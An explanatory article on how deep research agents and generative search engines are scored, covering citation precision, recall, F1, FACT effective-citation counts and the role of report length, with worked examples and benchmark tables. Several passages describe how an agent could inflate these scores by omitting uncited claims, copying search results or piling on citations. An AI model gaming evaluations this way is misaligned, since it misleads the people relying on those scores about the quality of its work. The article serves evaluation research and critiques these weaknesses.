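# How citation counts and answer length are used to judge deep research agents, and what those metrics miss

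## Why cited research reports are scored by their citations and length

A deep research agent is an AI system that answers a question by repeatedly searching the web or the scientific literature, reading what it finds and writing a long report with citations. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) describes one that combines hundreds of online sources into a report in tens of minutes, and Google, Perplexity and Anthropic have similar products. A literature-synthesis agent is a deep research agent that answers from scientific papers.

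Companies and academic groups compare deep research agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a method for scoring the answers. Scoring is hard because a report of several thousand words has no single correct version. Evaluators therefore mostly grade what they can check: whether the cited sources support the claims, how many citations there are, and how much of the subject the report covers. A longer report has room for more citations and more subject matter, whether or not the extra text helps the reader. As a result, length affects these scores even though they weren't designed to measure it.

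### From question to report

OpenAI's *Deep research* (2025), a guide for ChatGPT users, suggests requests such as a report on how coming banking regulations may affect capital ratios at large international banks. Many people make requests like this. In *DeepResearch Bench*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) started with 96,147 queries that people had typed into a chatbot with web search. They used a language model to select those that call for several rounds of searching, some analysis and a written report, which left 44,019 queries, or 46%.

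*Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa, 2026) describes how Ai2 Asta, a literature-synthesis agent from the Allen Institute for AI, produces a cited report from a question. Asta turns the question into two searches, one by keyword over abstracts and one by meaning over passages from full papers. It keeps the 50 most relevant passages, pulls quotes from them and sorts the quotes by theme. Each theme becomes a section of the report, with citations to the papers for the claims it contains.

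Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa asked Asta the same ten questions twice, on 29 October and 2 November 2025. The reports ran from 1,461 to 3,716 words, cited 8 to 42 papers, and had 35 to 113 in-text citations. Longer reports usually cited more papers. Length could also change a lot when the same question was repeated. The report on schools of thought in research evaluation had 1,792 words and 56 citations the first time, and 3,716 words and 87 citations four days later.

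Generative search engines, which are older and simpler than deep research agents, provide a short example. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) shows a three-sentence answer to the question "What are the latest discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope?" The first sentence explains what the telescope is for and has no citation. The second credits Webb with the first direct image of an exoplanet and with a picture of the Pillars of Creation, and it cites a NASA page and a CNN page. The CNN page describes the picture of the Pillars, but the NASA page reports that Webb confirmed an exoplanet for the first time, not that it photographed one. The third sentence describes plans to study the next interstellar object, and the NASA page cited there fully supports it.

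A claim is one checkable statement in the text, a citation is the marker that connects a claim to a document, and a source is that document. In the Webb answer, only one sentence in three has full support, but readers have to open the links to discover this because the answer looks evenly sourced throughout.

### Why there is no answer key

Many tests of AI systems use exact-match grading, which compares the system's output with a stored right answer. That works for a date or a number. But Du and colleagues say a standard answer to a complex research question is "almost impossible" to establish, and Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *DREAM* that two experts given the same question will write different reports that may be equally good.

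The correct answer to a research question can also change. One test question in *DREAM* asks for an update on TikTok's legal status in the United States. In mid-December 2025, its owner, ByteDance, signed a deal to create a US joint venture. An answer key written at the start of that month would have been out of date by the end of it.

Experts can handle all this, but they are slow. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) asked experts to read and rank three reports on a computer science question. Each comparison took 45 to 50 minutes, or 90 minutes when the experts also graded relevance, coverage and citations separately. The main part of the study covered 200 questions with two experts for each, which comes to at least 300 hours of reading at about $31 an hour. The experts still agreed with each other on only 55% of the pairs.

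It takes less work to decide in advance what a good report should contain and write a rubric, a list of points or qualities against which a grader marks the report. A rubric can be reused for every new system, but somebody has to write it. The experts behind the benchmark ResearchRubrics spent more than 2,800 hours on rubrics for 101 questions, roughly 28 hours per question. Other teams have a language model draft the rubric. Nearly all of them leave the marking to a language-model judge, which receives the question, the report and the grading instructions and returns a score.

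Checking citations takes even less preparation, because the report itself contains the claims and sources to be checked. Du and colleagues use a language model to extract each claim and the web address it cites. A tool downloads the page, and the model answers yes or no on whether the page supports the claim. Nobody has to know the right answer to the original question. Readers can make the same check themselves, and OpenAI tells its users to review the underlying sources before they rely on a report. Software for checking citations has also reached working scientists. In *Google Antigravity*, Mazumdar, Willmore and colleagues (2026) announced a Citation Checker in December 2026.

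Five quantities come up again and again in this kind of evaluation.

- Citation precision is the share of a report's citations that support the claims they accompany.
- Citation recall is the share of a report's claims that have full support from their citations.
- A citation count is the number of citations in a report, or the number that pass the support check.
- Coverage is the share of the points a good answer needs that the report contains.
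- Length is the number of words, which benchmarks rarely grade but which limits how much a report can cite and cover.

### The 2023 audit of generative search engines

Citation precision and recall, in the form most benchmarks now use, come from the paper with the Webb example. In it, Liu and colleagues asked how far people could trust generative search engines, which answer a query in a paragraph or so with links. They took their standard, verifiability, from Wikipedia, whose policy requires the given sources to fully support each statement.

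The researchers gave the same 1,450 queries to Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat in February and March 2023. The queries included ordinary Google searches, questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", how-to topics, and essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. Thirty-four human annotators first rated how fluent and how useful each answer seemed, on five-point scales. They then marked whether the cited pages fully supported each sentence, and how much support each citation gave. Every sentence about the outside world needed a source, even an obvious one such as "The Pope is Catholic". Each answer took about four minutes to grade. When three annotators graded the same answer, they agreed on more than 82% of judgments.

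On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they accompanied. Both figures are plain averages over four very different products:

| Engine (early 2023) | Sentences with full support | Citations that support their sentence | Perceived usefulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
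| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

YouChat rarely cited anything, and excluding it raises the average for sentences to 65%. The figures also describe early 2023 products that wrote short answers, so they don't show how well a deep research agent cites in 2026. People still quote them as evidence that citation quality needs checking.

The last two columns of the table show that Bing Chat had the most reliable citations and the lowest usefulness rating, while YouChat had the least reliable citations and the highest usefulness rating. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between citation precision and perceived usefulness, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation. But that correlation is between only four pairs of averages, and the usefulness ratings differ by less than 0.3 of a point, so it can't establish that better citations generally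 make answers worse.

Their suggested explanation is that engines with high precision tended to copy or closely paraphrase the pages they cited, Bing Chat most of all. Copied text nearly always passes a support check, because the source contains the same words, but it may not answer the question. For an essay question on whether cooperation or competition guides the evolution of society, the search results dealt mainly with biological evolution. Bing Chat copied from them anyway, so its citations were accurate but its answer didn't address the question.

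Support checks had a visible weakness from the start, because they compare a sentence with a page and make almost no use of the user's question. Liu and colleagues also noted that verifiability is not the same as truth.

### Which benchmarks use which scores

Four minutes of human work per answer was affordable for a paragraph. For reports of several thousand words, evaluators kept the two measures and handed the checking to language models. Hwang and colleagues list 17 benchmarks for scientific or research-oriented systems, with the kinds of score each one uses. Tallying their list gives this picture:

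| What the benchmark scores | Benchmarks out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Citation precision, citation recall or both | 14 |
| Citation precision | 13 |
| Citation recall | 11 |
| Points or qualities on a rubric | 11 |
| Agreement with a set of known facts | 6 |
| Relevance of each paragraph to the question | 1 |

The labels are approximate. Hwang and colleagues list DeepResearch Bench as measuring citation recall, but Du and colleagues report a form of precision and the number of supported citations per report, which they call effective citations. The list gives ResearchRubrics no citation score, but its rubrics include items on citation quality. Counting ResearchRubrics, citations affect the result in at least 15 of the 17.

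Ben Avraham and colleagues found a similar pattern when they sorted the grading criteria of five existing benchmarks into four groups: presentation, compliance with the task (which includes coverage), depth of analysis, and quality of sources. All five benchmarks have criteria in every group. To grade source quality, four of them run a pipeline that compares claims with the cited pages, while the fifth, ResearchRubrics, relies on rubric items written by people. The researchers criticize such evaluators for seldom looking beyond the cited page to check whether a claim is true.

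Neither survey has a category for length or brevity. The closest is the relevance score in the table, which belongs to ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of computer science questions from the Allen Institute for AI. A language-model judge flags paragraphs that don't address the question, and the report loses credit for them. Hwang and colleagues, who work at the same institute, believe this is the first measure of its kind for deep research systems. The score has no obvious way to penalize a report that stays on topic but uses twice as many words as it needs.

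Newer work has mostly added more measures of the same kind. *TVIR* (2026), a benchmark for reports that mix text and images, includes the average number of effective citations alongside its citation quality score, specifically to measure the total amount of supported information. *DRBench Pro* (November 2026) mainly measures coverage, which it divides into breadth across research directions and depth along chains of related knowledge.

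The older benchmarks are still in use. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) compares the team's agent with those of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on DeepResearch Bench, its successor DeepResearch Bench II, and ResearchRubrics. On ResearchRubrics, the four agents scored between 76 and 87 out of 100 for meeting explicit requirements, but only between 33 and 67 for citation quality. Citations therefore still separate current systems, at least when scored by one language-model judge. The LongCat team left out the effective-citation count and advised anyone who reports it to give the output length too, because the count is sensitive to length.

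Still, length is not a good stand-in for quality. In *UNH @ Rag4Reports*, Tran, McCarthy and colleagues describe the dominant measures for systems that write from retrieved documents as whether a report contains the needed content and whether its citations support the text. They entered several automatic judges in a 2026 contest to reproduce a ranking of such systems based on human assessments. One judge counted characters and ranked the longest reports highest. Its agreement with the human-based ranking was 0.22 on Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A judge that checked only whether the cited documents supported the text reached 0.56, and random scores reached −0.14. The contest's official ranking weighted citation support heavily, which favoured the citation checker.

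## How citation precision and citation recall are computed

Liu and colleagues had people mark every sentence and every citation. Weeks later, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) automated the marking in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, which introduced the benchmark ALCE (Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation). Many later benchmarks use some version of its procedure.

An evaluator splits the report into claims, sets aside those that need no citation, and pairs the rest with their sources. It then retrieves the text of the sources, judges whether that text supports the claims, and averages the results. Every step involves a choice, and some can change the score for the same report by ten points or more.

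A small example makes the choices easier to follow. Suppose a report has ten claims and nine citations.

- Claims 1 to 6 have one citation each, and each source fully supports its claim.
- Claim 7 has two citations. Each source supports half of the claim, and together they support all of it.
- Claim 8 has one citation, and the source does not support it.
- Claims 9 and 10 have no citation.

Claims 1 to 7 have full support, so recall is 7/10, or 70%. Precision is the share of the nine citations that support their claims. If sources can support a claim jointly, eight citations count and precision is 8/9, or 89%. If each source must support the claim alone, the two citations on claim 7 also fail and precision is 6/9, or 67%.

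### Splitting the report into claims

The simplest unit is the sentence, which both Liu and colleagues and Gao and colleagues used. Where the answer is a list, Gao and colleagues count each item as a claim. But a sentence can contain more than one claim. Liu and colleagues give the example "Cups can be made of glass or plastic", with one source for glass and another for plastic. If the plastic source is wrong, the whole sentence fails, even though half of it is well supported.

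A checker can also wrongly accept a sentence because most of it is right. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives a biomedical example, a sentence claiming that a gene variant, APOE4, increases two processes in lab-grown neurons and causes certain neurons to degenerate. The evidence supports the two increases but shows that the variant delays the degeneration. An automatic checker accepted the whole sentence. It rejected the false part only after a program had split the sentence into three claims.

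Splitting sentences into smaller claims changes the score even when the checker makes no mistakes. A sentence with three facts, two of them supported, scores 0 out of 1 as a single claim and 2 out of 3 as three claims. This makes recall figures hard to compare across benchmarks that split sentences differently. Splitting can also remove context. The annotators in the 2023 audit had the question and the full answer in view when they judged each sentence, but a program given only "It also lowers cholesterol" can't identify what "it" refers to.

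### Deciding which claims need a citation

Liu and colleagues wanted a source even for obvious facts. They exempted only things like questions to the user and a chatbot's statements about itself, such as "As a language model, I do not have the ability to ban books." Gao and colleagues counted every sentence, because almost all sentences in their short answers contained information that needed a source.

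Long reports have more introductions, transitions and summaries, and later evaluators often exclude some of these from the calculation. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He et al., 2024) checks only "citation-worthy" statements, meaning scientific claims that need justification. In ScholarQA-CS2, described in *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy et al., 2025), the language-model judge is instructed to skip sentences with high-level introductory information.

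Exemptions like these are sensible, but they let the judge set the denominator of recall. If the judge treats claims 9 and 10 in the example as introductory, recall rises from 7/10 to 7/8, or 88%.

*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training deep research agents, uses a different rule. Its judge checks whether each uncited claim needs a citation. Recall is 0 for a claim that needs one and 1 for a claim that doesn't. Precision is 1 in both cases because the agent added no irrelevant citation. The method combines recall and precision for each claim, then averages over all claims. The example report scores 0.7 if claims 9 and 10 need citations and 0.9 if they don't. Under this rule, a transition sentence earns as much as a well-sourced finding, so extra transitions would raise the average.

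### Pairing claims with sources

A citation marker doesn't show how much of the preceding text it covers. Liu and colleagues counted only the citations inside a sentence, but noted that a marker after two statements could support both or just the second.

One example is a sample answer about the social impact of sport in the *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026). TREC is a long-running series of search evaluations organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Three consecutive sentences in the answer deal with inclusion, covering in turn disparities in leadership, women's participation, and the cost of equipment and coaching. Only the last has a citation, so on a strict reading the first two have no source. Under ScholarQA-CS2, all three could share the citation, because its judging method allows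 this for consecutive sentences, which often share citations in academic writing.

The lenient reading can credit a source for a claim that didn't come from it. The judge in *CompareDR* (2026) therefore treats the links in a passage as candidate sources and doesn't assume that each one supports every statement there. Human annotators also have to work out which citation belongs to which statement. Under the guidelines in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), they look for a sentence's citation in earlier sentences, the surrounding paragraph and the reference list at the end. They compare reports with notes from several cooperating agents, and each note has its own reference numbering, so source 3 in one note may be a different page from source 3 in another.

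The TREC track avoids most of this by requiring answers as structured data that lists the identifiers of the cited documents with each sentence. This is practical for a contest that limits answers to 400 words, but evaluators of commercial agents usually have to work with reports in the format the product provides.

### Getting the text of the sources

In ALCE, systems cite 100-word passages from a stored collection, so nothing has to be downloaded. Gao and colleagues chose that length partly because people can check it easily. Web agents cite whole pages, which must be downloaded and may be too long to check easily. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), a tool downloads each page and a small language model summarises it for the judge. If the summary omits a figure that a claim depends on, the judge may find the evidence insufficient even though the figure is on the page.

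Some cited pages won't load. *CompareDR* has a separate label for insufficient material and does not let its judge treat a failed download as a contradiction, but the evaluator still has to decide how to count citations with that label in the average. Suppose the pages behind claims 5 and 6 fail to load. If those two citations count as failures, precision in the example falls from 8/9 to 6/9, or 67%. If the evaluator drops them, precision is 6/7, or 86%, which assumes that the missing pages would have supported their claims about as often as the others did.

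Other evaluators never look at the full source. *InsightRAG* (2026) instructs its judge to be conservative and to apply ALCE's definitions to citation entries, which usually consist of a title, a web address or other metadata. A title normally gives a paper's topic but not its detailed results, so a specific claim can fail this test even if the paper supports it.

ScholarQA-CS2 relies on quotes that the agent supplies with each citation. The judge can see the evidence that the agent says it used without anyone having to download the cited paper, but the scoring doesn't include a check that the paper exists or contains the quote.

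### Judging support

The annotators in the 2023 audit judged whether a reader would accept the statement "According to the cited pages, [claim]." ALCE automates this check with a natural language inference model, which is trained to classify whether one text implies another. The model outputs either 1 for yes or 0 for no.

Human judges and newer language-model judges can also say that a source supports part of a claim, and benchmarks differ in how they score partial support. In the TREC track, Upadhyay and colleagues give 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Because partial support earns points, a lenient judge raises the score. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), human judges tended to choose "no support" where GPT-4o chose "partial support", and systems got lower scores from the humans.

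### The ALCE formulas

ALCE's formulas use a function φ(text, claim), which is 1 if the text implies the claim and 0 if it doesn't. Let *s* be a claim and *C* the set of passages it cites.

- **Recall of a claim.** Recall is 1 if *C* contains at least one passage and φ(all of *C*, *s*) = 1. Otherwise it is 0.
- **Irrelevant citation.** A citation *c* is irrelevant if φ(*c*, *s*) = 0 and φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1.
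- **Precision of a citation.** Precision is 1 if the claim has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. Otherwise it is 0.

The recall of a report is the average over its claims, and the precision is the average over its citations.

A citation is irrelevant if its source doesn't support the claim alone and the claim would still be fully supported without it. For claim 7 in the example, neither source is enough alone, but removing either one leaves half the claim unsupported, so neither citation is irrelevant. If claim 1 got an extra citation to an unrelated page, that citation would be irrelevant, because the page doesn't support the claim and the claim is fully supported without it. Precision would fall from 8/9 to 8/10. An extra source that fully supports claim 1 would not lower precision. Gao and colleagues allowed this deliberately, because people often cite several sources for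 an important claim, such as medical advice.

A citation also counts as precise only if its claim has full support. For example, claim 8 has only one source, which doesn't support it. Removing that source still leaves the claim unsupported, so without this condition the test would not flag the citation and it would count as precise.

ALCE's recall and precision are equal if every claim has exactly one citation. In one of Gao and colleagues' experiments, a model answered from memory and a program attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. Recall and precision were both 26.7% on one set of questions and 15.5% on another. The two scores can differ only when some claims have no citation or more than one.

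Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the necessity test can't detect partial support. Liu and colleagues give the example of a claim that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, with one source for each benefit. ALCE counts both citations. But if the writer adds a second source on cardiovascular health, removing either cardiovascular source would still leave the claim fully supported, and neither supports the whole claim alone. The test therefore flags both as irrelevant, and precision for that claim drops from 2/2 to 1/3.

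Liu and colleagues' rule for human annotators handles this case better. It counts a partially supporting citation if the sources together fully support the claim and no single source does, so all three citations would count. Gao and colleagues could not automate that rule in 2023 because no available model judged partial support well, including ChatGPT, which they tried. When Gao and colleagues compared their program with human annotators, the humans agreed with only 66% of its "irrelevant" labels, so the flaw is not rare in practice.

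*Wyvern* (2026), which generates reports from text and other media, uses ALCE's equations, including the necessity test. Zheng, Su and colleagues (2026) also cite ALCE as the protocol for *SciLENS*, a literature-synthesis agent, but they describe precision as whether the cited document implies the sentence, which sounds like checking one source at a time. So two papers can both cite ALCE and still treat claim 7 differently.

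### The ScholarQA-CS2 formulas

ScholarQA-CS2 keeps joint support for recall but gives more credit for weak evidence.

- **Recall of a claim.** A claim gets 1 if some combination of its citations fully supports it and at least one of them has a supporting quote. It gets 0.5 if the judge bases its support on titles alone, and otherwise 0.
- **Precision of a citation.** A citation gets 1 if it supports at least part of the claim, 0.5 if it does so without a quote, and otherwise 0.

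Recall is again an average over claims. For precision, Bragg and colleagues average the citation scores within each claim, then average across claims. In the example, claims 1 to 7 score 1 and claim 8 scores 0. Claims 9 and 10 have no citations, so precision over the remaining claims is 7/8, or 88%.

Averaging by claim limits the effect of adding many sources to an easy claim. If claim 1 had 20 good citations instead of one, precision over all citations would rise from 8/9 to 27/28 (96%), but the average by claim would stay at 7/8.

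Giving credit for partial support raises the agent's precision score. Suppose the source for claim 8 supports half of that claim. ALCE still gives the citation no credit, because the claim as a whole lacks support. ScholarQA-CS2 gives it full credit, so precision rises to 100%. Recall stays at 70% because claim 8 is still not fully supported.

The table shows the results of applying four rules to the same report. The last rule comes from *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, which defines precision as the share of cited claims that are supported.

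| Rule for precision | Example report | If claim 8's source supports half of it |
|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 8/9 = 89% | 8/9 = 89% |
| Each source must support the claim alone | 6/9 = 67% | 6/9 = 67% |
| ScholarQA-CS2 (with quotes for every source) | 7/8 = 88% | 8/8 = 100% |
| Share of cited claims with support | 7/8 = 88% | 7/8 = 88% |

Titles get half credit as a compromise because, as Hwang and colleagues explain, language models without a search tool often return only titles, and copyright can keep an agent from accessing a paper's full text. If an agent gave only titles for the sources of claims 5 and 6, its recall would fall from 7/10 to 6/10 and its precision from 7/8 to 6/8.

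The test for those half points is weak because the judge counts a title as supporting a claim if it suggests that the paper is probably relevant to it. For example, a title about image classification with neural networks is equally relevant to the claim that these networks beat older methods and to the claim that they don't.

These details have a large effect on the benchmark's results because citations make up half of the overall score, which is a plain average of citation recall, citation precision, answer relevance and coverage.

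### Checking sources one by one or together

The gap between 67% and 89% in the example comes from a single claim with two sources. Deep research agents are meant to combine sources, so their reports may contain many such claims. DeepResearch Bench nevertheless computes citation accuracy with the strict rule, which checks each source alone.

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) encountered this rule in *A Tale of Two Graphs* when they tested their agent, DualGraph. Besides an outline of the report, DualGraph keeps a knowledge graph, a map of the people, concepts and relations it has found so far, and uses gaps in the map to decide what to search for next. The researchers ran the agent with and without the graph on DeepResearch Bench. They then took 20 random cases and had all the citations for each claim judged together.

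| Citation accuracy | With knowledge graph | Without knowledge graph |
|---|---|---|
| One by one, agent running on GPT-4.1 | 56.2% | 60.0% |
| One by one, agent running on GPT-5 | 57.6% | 61.2% |
| Together, 20 sampled cases | 90.5% | 90.4% |

Under the strict rule, the graph seems to lower the citation score by almost four points. The difference disappears when several sources can jointly support a claim, and both versions score about 90%. Shi and colleagues conclude that the strict rule underestimates agents whose claims draw on several sources.

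That explanation is plausible, but 20 cases are a small sample, and the researchers had an interest in defending their agent. They also give no one-by-one score for the same 20 cases, so part of the rise from below 60% to 90% could come from the sample.

Joint checking is also biased, because it gives one verdict for all of a claim's sources. A useless citation goes unnoticed if it accompanies a good one, so an agent that attaches five sources to every claim would benefit even if only one of them was useful. The 90% is therefore better read as the share of cited claims with adequate support than as the share of useful citations.

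ALCE's necessity test is meant to credit sources that support a claim only in combination, while still catching irrelevant ones, but it requires more judgments. For a claim with three sources, a joint check needs one judgment and a one-by-one check needs three. ALCE may need seven, with one for all the sources together, three for each source alone, and three for the set with one source missing. With hundreds of citations per system and a language model as the judge, the extra judgments add considerable computation.

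### Why precision needs recall

Precision measures only the citations a report contains. An agent that isn't sure whether a source supports a claim can keep the claim and omit the citation without lowering its precision. In the example, an agent that cited only claim 1 would have a precision of 100%, even though the other nine claims would remain in the report without a source for the reader to check.

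Results on DeepResearch Bench show that a system can have high citation precision without sourcing its report thoroughly. In Shi and colleagues' comparison, Claude 3.5 with web search had the highest citation accuracy, at 94%, with about nine supported citations per report. GPT-4.1 reached 86% with about four, and DualGraph on GPT-5 had 58% with about 80. Claude and GPT-4.1 may have avoided risky citations or may simply have cited little, and the figures don't show which. But citation accuracy alone would rank both far above DualGraph, and it doesn't account for the claims they left without a source.

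Recall counts those claims, so citing only claim 1 in the example would reduce it from 70% to 10%. Recall has the opposite weakness, because extra citations can't lower it if the judge reads them correctly. Liu and colleagues point out that a response could get high recall by citing every page on the internet for each statement. Its precision would be very low, since most of those pages are irrelevant to the statement.

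Many evaluators combine the two measures in an F1 score, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it stays close to the lower of the two. The original example, with 89% precision and 70% recall, has an F1 of 78%. The version that cites only claim 1 has 100% precision and 10% recall, so its F1 is 18%. An ordinary average would be 55%. Asai and colleagues use F1 as their main measure of citation quality.

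Two methods can have almost the same F1 score but differ in precision and recall. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) compares two ways of adding citations to answers by the same language model. When the model added its own, recall was 61.4% and precision 58.1%. When a much smaller specialised model added them, recall was 54.8% and precision 65.9%. The F1 scores were 59.7 and 59.8. Readers who need a source for every statement would be better off with the model's own citations, while those who mainly want to avoid useless links would prefer the specialised model's.

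F1 also does not penalize copying. Gao and colleagues tested a fake system that returned the top search result as its answer and cited that passage. It scored 99.4% on both recall and precision. A version that returned only the first two sentences scored 98.7% on both, but its answers contained just 18.9% of the expected short answers, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT. ALCE exposes these tricks only because it also measures fluency and correctness.

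An agent can raise its scores as effectively by leaving claims out as by copying. If the agent in the example deleted claims 8, 9 and 10, its precision, recall and F1 would all be 100%, although it would have found no new evidence. Because all three measures are proportions, a report with one well-sourced sentence gets the same perfect score as a report with fifty.

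## What a count of supported citations measures

A count of supported citations rises with the amount of sourced material in a report, unlike citation precision and recall. The best-known count comes from FACT (Framework for Factual Abundance and Citation Trustworthiness), the part of DeepResearch Bench that grades citations. FACT scores each agent on citation accuracy, which is the share of citations that pass a support check, and on effective citations, which is the average number of passing citations per report.

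### How FACT works

Du and colleagues describe a procedure with four steps.

1. A language-model judge lists the report's cited claims and pairs each one with the web address of its source. A claim with two sources gives two pairs.
2. The judge looks for pairs that have the same address and state exactly the same fact, and keeps only one of them.
3. A tool called Jina Reader downloads the text of each page.
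4. The judge decides, yes or no, whether the page gives enough evidence for the claim.

For each task *t*, let *U* be the number of pairs left after step 2 and *S* the number that pass step 4. The scores are then:

- **Accuracy on one task** = *S* ÷ *U*, or 0 if the report has no pairs.
- **Citation accuracy** = the average of those accuracies over all tasks.
- **Effective citations** = the sum of *S* over all tasks ÷ the number of tasks.

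Because FACT checks each source alone, six of the nine pairs in the earlier example report pass, which gives it six effective citations. The calculation excludes claims 9 and 10 because they have no source.

The count depends on how finely the judge divides the text. Claim 7 has one source for each half. If the judge splits it into two claims and matches each to the right source, both pairs pass, and the same report has eight effective citations.

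Du and colleagues compared their original judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with human annotators on 100 pairs. Its verdicts matched 96% of the human "support" verdicts and 92% of the "not support" verdicts. These errors are small next to the differences between agents. But the comparison used pairs already on the list, so it didn't test whether the judge had found all the cited claims or divided them sensibly.

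### The 2025 results

In April and May 2025, Du and colleagues collected reports from 16 systems on 100 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese. The table shows six of the systems. The last two columns are estimates based on dividing effective citations by citation accuracy.

| System | Effective citations | Citation accuracy | Pairs per report (estimate) | Unsupported pairs (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
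| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 111.21 | 81.44% | 137 | 25 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 40.79 | 77.96% | 52 | 12 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 32.48 | 93.68% | 35 | 2 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 31.26 | 90.24% | 35 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 9.78 | 94.04% | 10 | 1 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 8.15 | 83.59% | 10 | 2 |

The estimates are approximate because citation accuracy is an average over tasks, so a short report counts as much as a long one. Suppose an agent writes one report with 100 pairs, 80 of them supported, and another with 10 pairs, all supported. Its citation accuracy is 90%, and it averages 45 effective citations per report. Dividing 45 by 0.9 gives an estimate of 50 pairs per report, but the true average is 55. The estimate is too low whenever reports with more citations are less accurate. Reports with no citations raise the estimate, because each one counts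 as zero accuracy and lowers the average.

A typical Gemini report had about three and a half times as many supported pairs as a Perplexity report, and about seven times as many unsupported ones. About one in five of Gemini's citations was unsupported, compared with about one in ten of Perplexity's. FACT reports the number of supported pairs and the citation accuracy separately, with no formula for combining them, so it doesn't determine which report is better.

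The count alone would favour careless citing, since an extra citation can raise it but never lower it. If Perplexity's agent added 50 pairs to each report and only half of them were supported, its effective citations would rise from 31 to 56, but its citation accuracy would fall from 90% to about 66%.

The systems also worked under different limits. Du and colleagues limited the language models with built-in search to five searches per report if the product had a setting for this. That limit may explain some of the gap between those models and the deep research agents.

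### The case for counting

An agent can't raise its effective citations by adding uncited text, linking to pages that don't support the claim, or repeating a fact from the same page. To score well, it has to find a lot of material and cite pages that support it. Du and colleagues therefore read Gemini's 111 effective citations as a sign of "superior information gathering capabilities".

The count also agrees fairly well with a separate measure of report quality. In DeepResearch Bench, a language model compares each report with a reference report on comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability. A score of 50 means the two reports are equally good. Gemini had the highest comprehensiveness score, 48.53, and the most effective citations, and OpenAI was second on both. Across all 16 systems, the rank correlation between the two measures is about 0.68, where 1 means the same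 order. The links themselves can't have raised the scores, because a cleaning step removes all citations before the model judges the reports.

This is decent evidence that agents with many supported citations tend to cover more, but the reference reports came from Gemini Deep Research itself, so the scoring may favour reports that resemble Gemini's. There are also large exceptions. Grok Deeper Search scored 37.97 on comprehensiveness with about 8 effective citations, while Gemini 2.5 Pro with ordinary web search scored 34.06 with about 33.

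### Later agents weaken the link

More recent agents don't fit the 2025 pattern as well. *FS-Researcher* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with two parts. One browses the web and files notes and saved pages in folders, and the other writes the report from those files. The researchers compared their agent with others on DeepResearch Bench, which five of the seven also worked on.

| Agent | Effective citations | Citation accuracy | Comprehensiveness |
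|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 165.34 | 78.30% | 49.51 |
| WebWeaver, on Qwen3 | 152.70 | 75.72% | 51.45 |
| FS-Researcher, on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 139.91 | 76.17% | 54.25 |
| FS-Researcher, on GPT-5 | 113.23 | 60.04% | 51.96 |
| FS-Researcher, on Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.67 | 78.20% | 51.25 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 39.79 | 75.01% | 46.46 |
| LangChain Open Deep Research, on GPT-5 | 22.44 | 34.74% | 50.06 |

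The most informative comparison is between FS-Researcher and Google's own product, which both use Gemini 2.5 Pro. FS-Researcher had about a third as many effective citations, at almost the same accuracy, and scored higher on comprehensiveness. LangChain's open-source agent also scored slightly higher than Google's product on comprehensiveness, although it had 22 effective citations and Google's had 165.

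FS-Researcher's lower accuracy on GPT-5 may come partly from formatting. Zhu and colleagues say GPT-5 tends to group several citations at the end of a paragraph, which can lead the judge to match a claim with the wrong source. A person who read the whole paragraph and opened all the links might find every claim supported.

Zhu and colleagues also tested the effect of more research by running FS-Researcher on GPT-5 for 3, 5 and 10 rounds of browsing on ten questions. With more rounds, the reports got longer and had more citations, and their scores for comprehensiveness, insight and instruction-following rose. Readability peaked at 51.93 after five rounds and fell to 51.66 after ten.

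That drop is tiny, but readability fell further on a question about the world's top insurance companies, from 59.32 after three rounds to 54.79 after ten. Technical terms and in-text citations had become denser, which made the report harder to follow. Zhu and colleagues consider this a presentation problem that a final rewrite can fix. The problem wouldn't show up in effective citations, which would only show that the report has more supported pairs.

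### Different judges give different counts

The Gemini agent has 111 effective citations in the original results and 165 in Zhu and colleagues' table. Shi and colleagues, who built the DualGraph agent, give Gemini only 53. They used GPT-4.1 to regrade the commercial agents' reports from DeepResearch Bench, so that every agent in their comparison had the same judge.

| Agent | Du and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
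|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 111.21 | 165.34 | 53.38 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 40.79 | 39.79 | 31.70 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 31.26 | not given | 21.69 |

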